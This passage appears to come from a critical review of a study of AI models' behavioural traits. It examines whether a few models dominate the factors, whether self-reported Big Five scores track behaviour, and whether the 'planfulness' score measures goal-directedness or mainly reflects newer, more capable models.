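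A few models can also dominate a factor. Four entries account for about 55% of the variance in absolutist scores, and one of them is the apparent duplicate entry for Claude Opus 4.5. Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-4o, account for about 37% of the variance in responsible scores. Leaving out OpenAI's models badly disrupted one of Contreras's factors, so the same check seems worth doing here.

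### Self-reported personality

Zhao and colleagues compared the six factors with the models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The energetic factor should match extraversion, but the correlation was only 0.07 (p = 0.58). They contrast this with a correlation of about 0.30 for people and conclude that models' self-reports are largely unrelated to their behaviour.

The p-values imply that about 65 models took the questionnaire. If those models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would be −0.18 to 0.31, which just includes 0.30. Using all 80 would narrow it to −0.15 to 0.29, just enough to exclude 0.30. But many of the models are related, so the 65 may be equivalent to only about 30 independent ones, which would widen the interval to roughly −0.30 to 0.42. The correlation therefore doesn't rule out a link as strong as the one in people.

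The human figure may also be too high a standard. Kocielnik and colleagues put the correlation between broad traits and specific behaviours in people at usually no more than about 0.20, and that value lies inside all three intervals. A low correlation could also mean that the two measures don't match, since writing "let me check" is not an obvious sign of extraversion.

The other comparisons strengthen the case against a link. Zhao and colleagues matched four of their factors to a Big Five trait. Planfulness correlated with conscientiousness at 0.12, and the responsible factor correlated with agreeableness at −0.20, the opposite of what they expected. The four matched correlations average at most about 0.03. Across all 30 pairs of factor and trait, the average absolute correlation was 0.11, and chance alone would produce about 0.10 with 65 models. The questionnaire therefore seems to predict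 these behaviours poorly, though a weak relationship remains possible.

### Working style and goal-directedness

The study gives good evidence that models differ in how they word their messages, and reasonable evidence that they differ in how often they pause to state a plan or analyse a result. A user could notice these differences, which partly carry over from one type of task to another. They are best described as differences in working style.

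The planfulness score doesn't measure how much of its ability a model uses, which is what Everitt and colleagues mean by goal-directedness. An agent that silently does everything it can would be fully goal-directed but score low on planfulness. An agent that states a plan at every step and abandons each one could score high, because the features don't record whether it followed its plans.

Planfulness correlates with task success at 0.38, but newer models are both more planful and generally more capable. Planfulness correlates with release date at 0.42. If success correlated with release date at 0.6, for instance, the correlation between planfulness and success among models of the same age would be only about 0.18. The success rates are also hard to compare, because the models did different tasks and the sample balances successes with failures.

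Three of the eight models in the block-stacking study also appear in the planfulness table. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the most goal-directed in that study, score slightly below average on planfulness, at −0.16 and −0.13. GPT-4o scores 0.73. Three models are far too few to show whether the two measures are related. To find out, researchers would need to give a few dozen models the same tasks, estimate what each could achieve at full effort, and check whether the more planful models come closer to that level.
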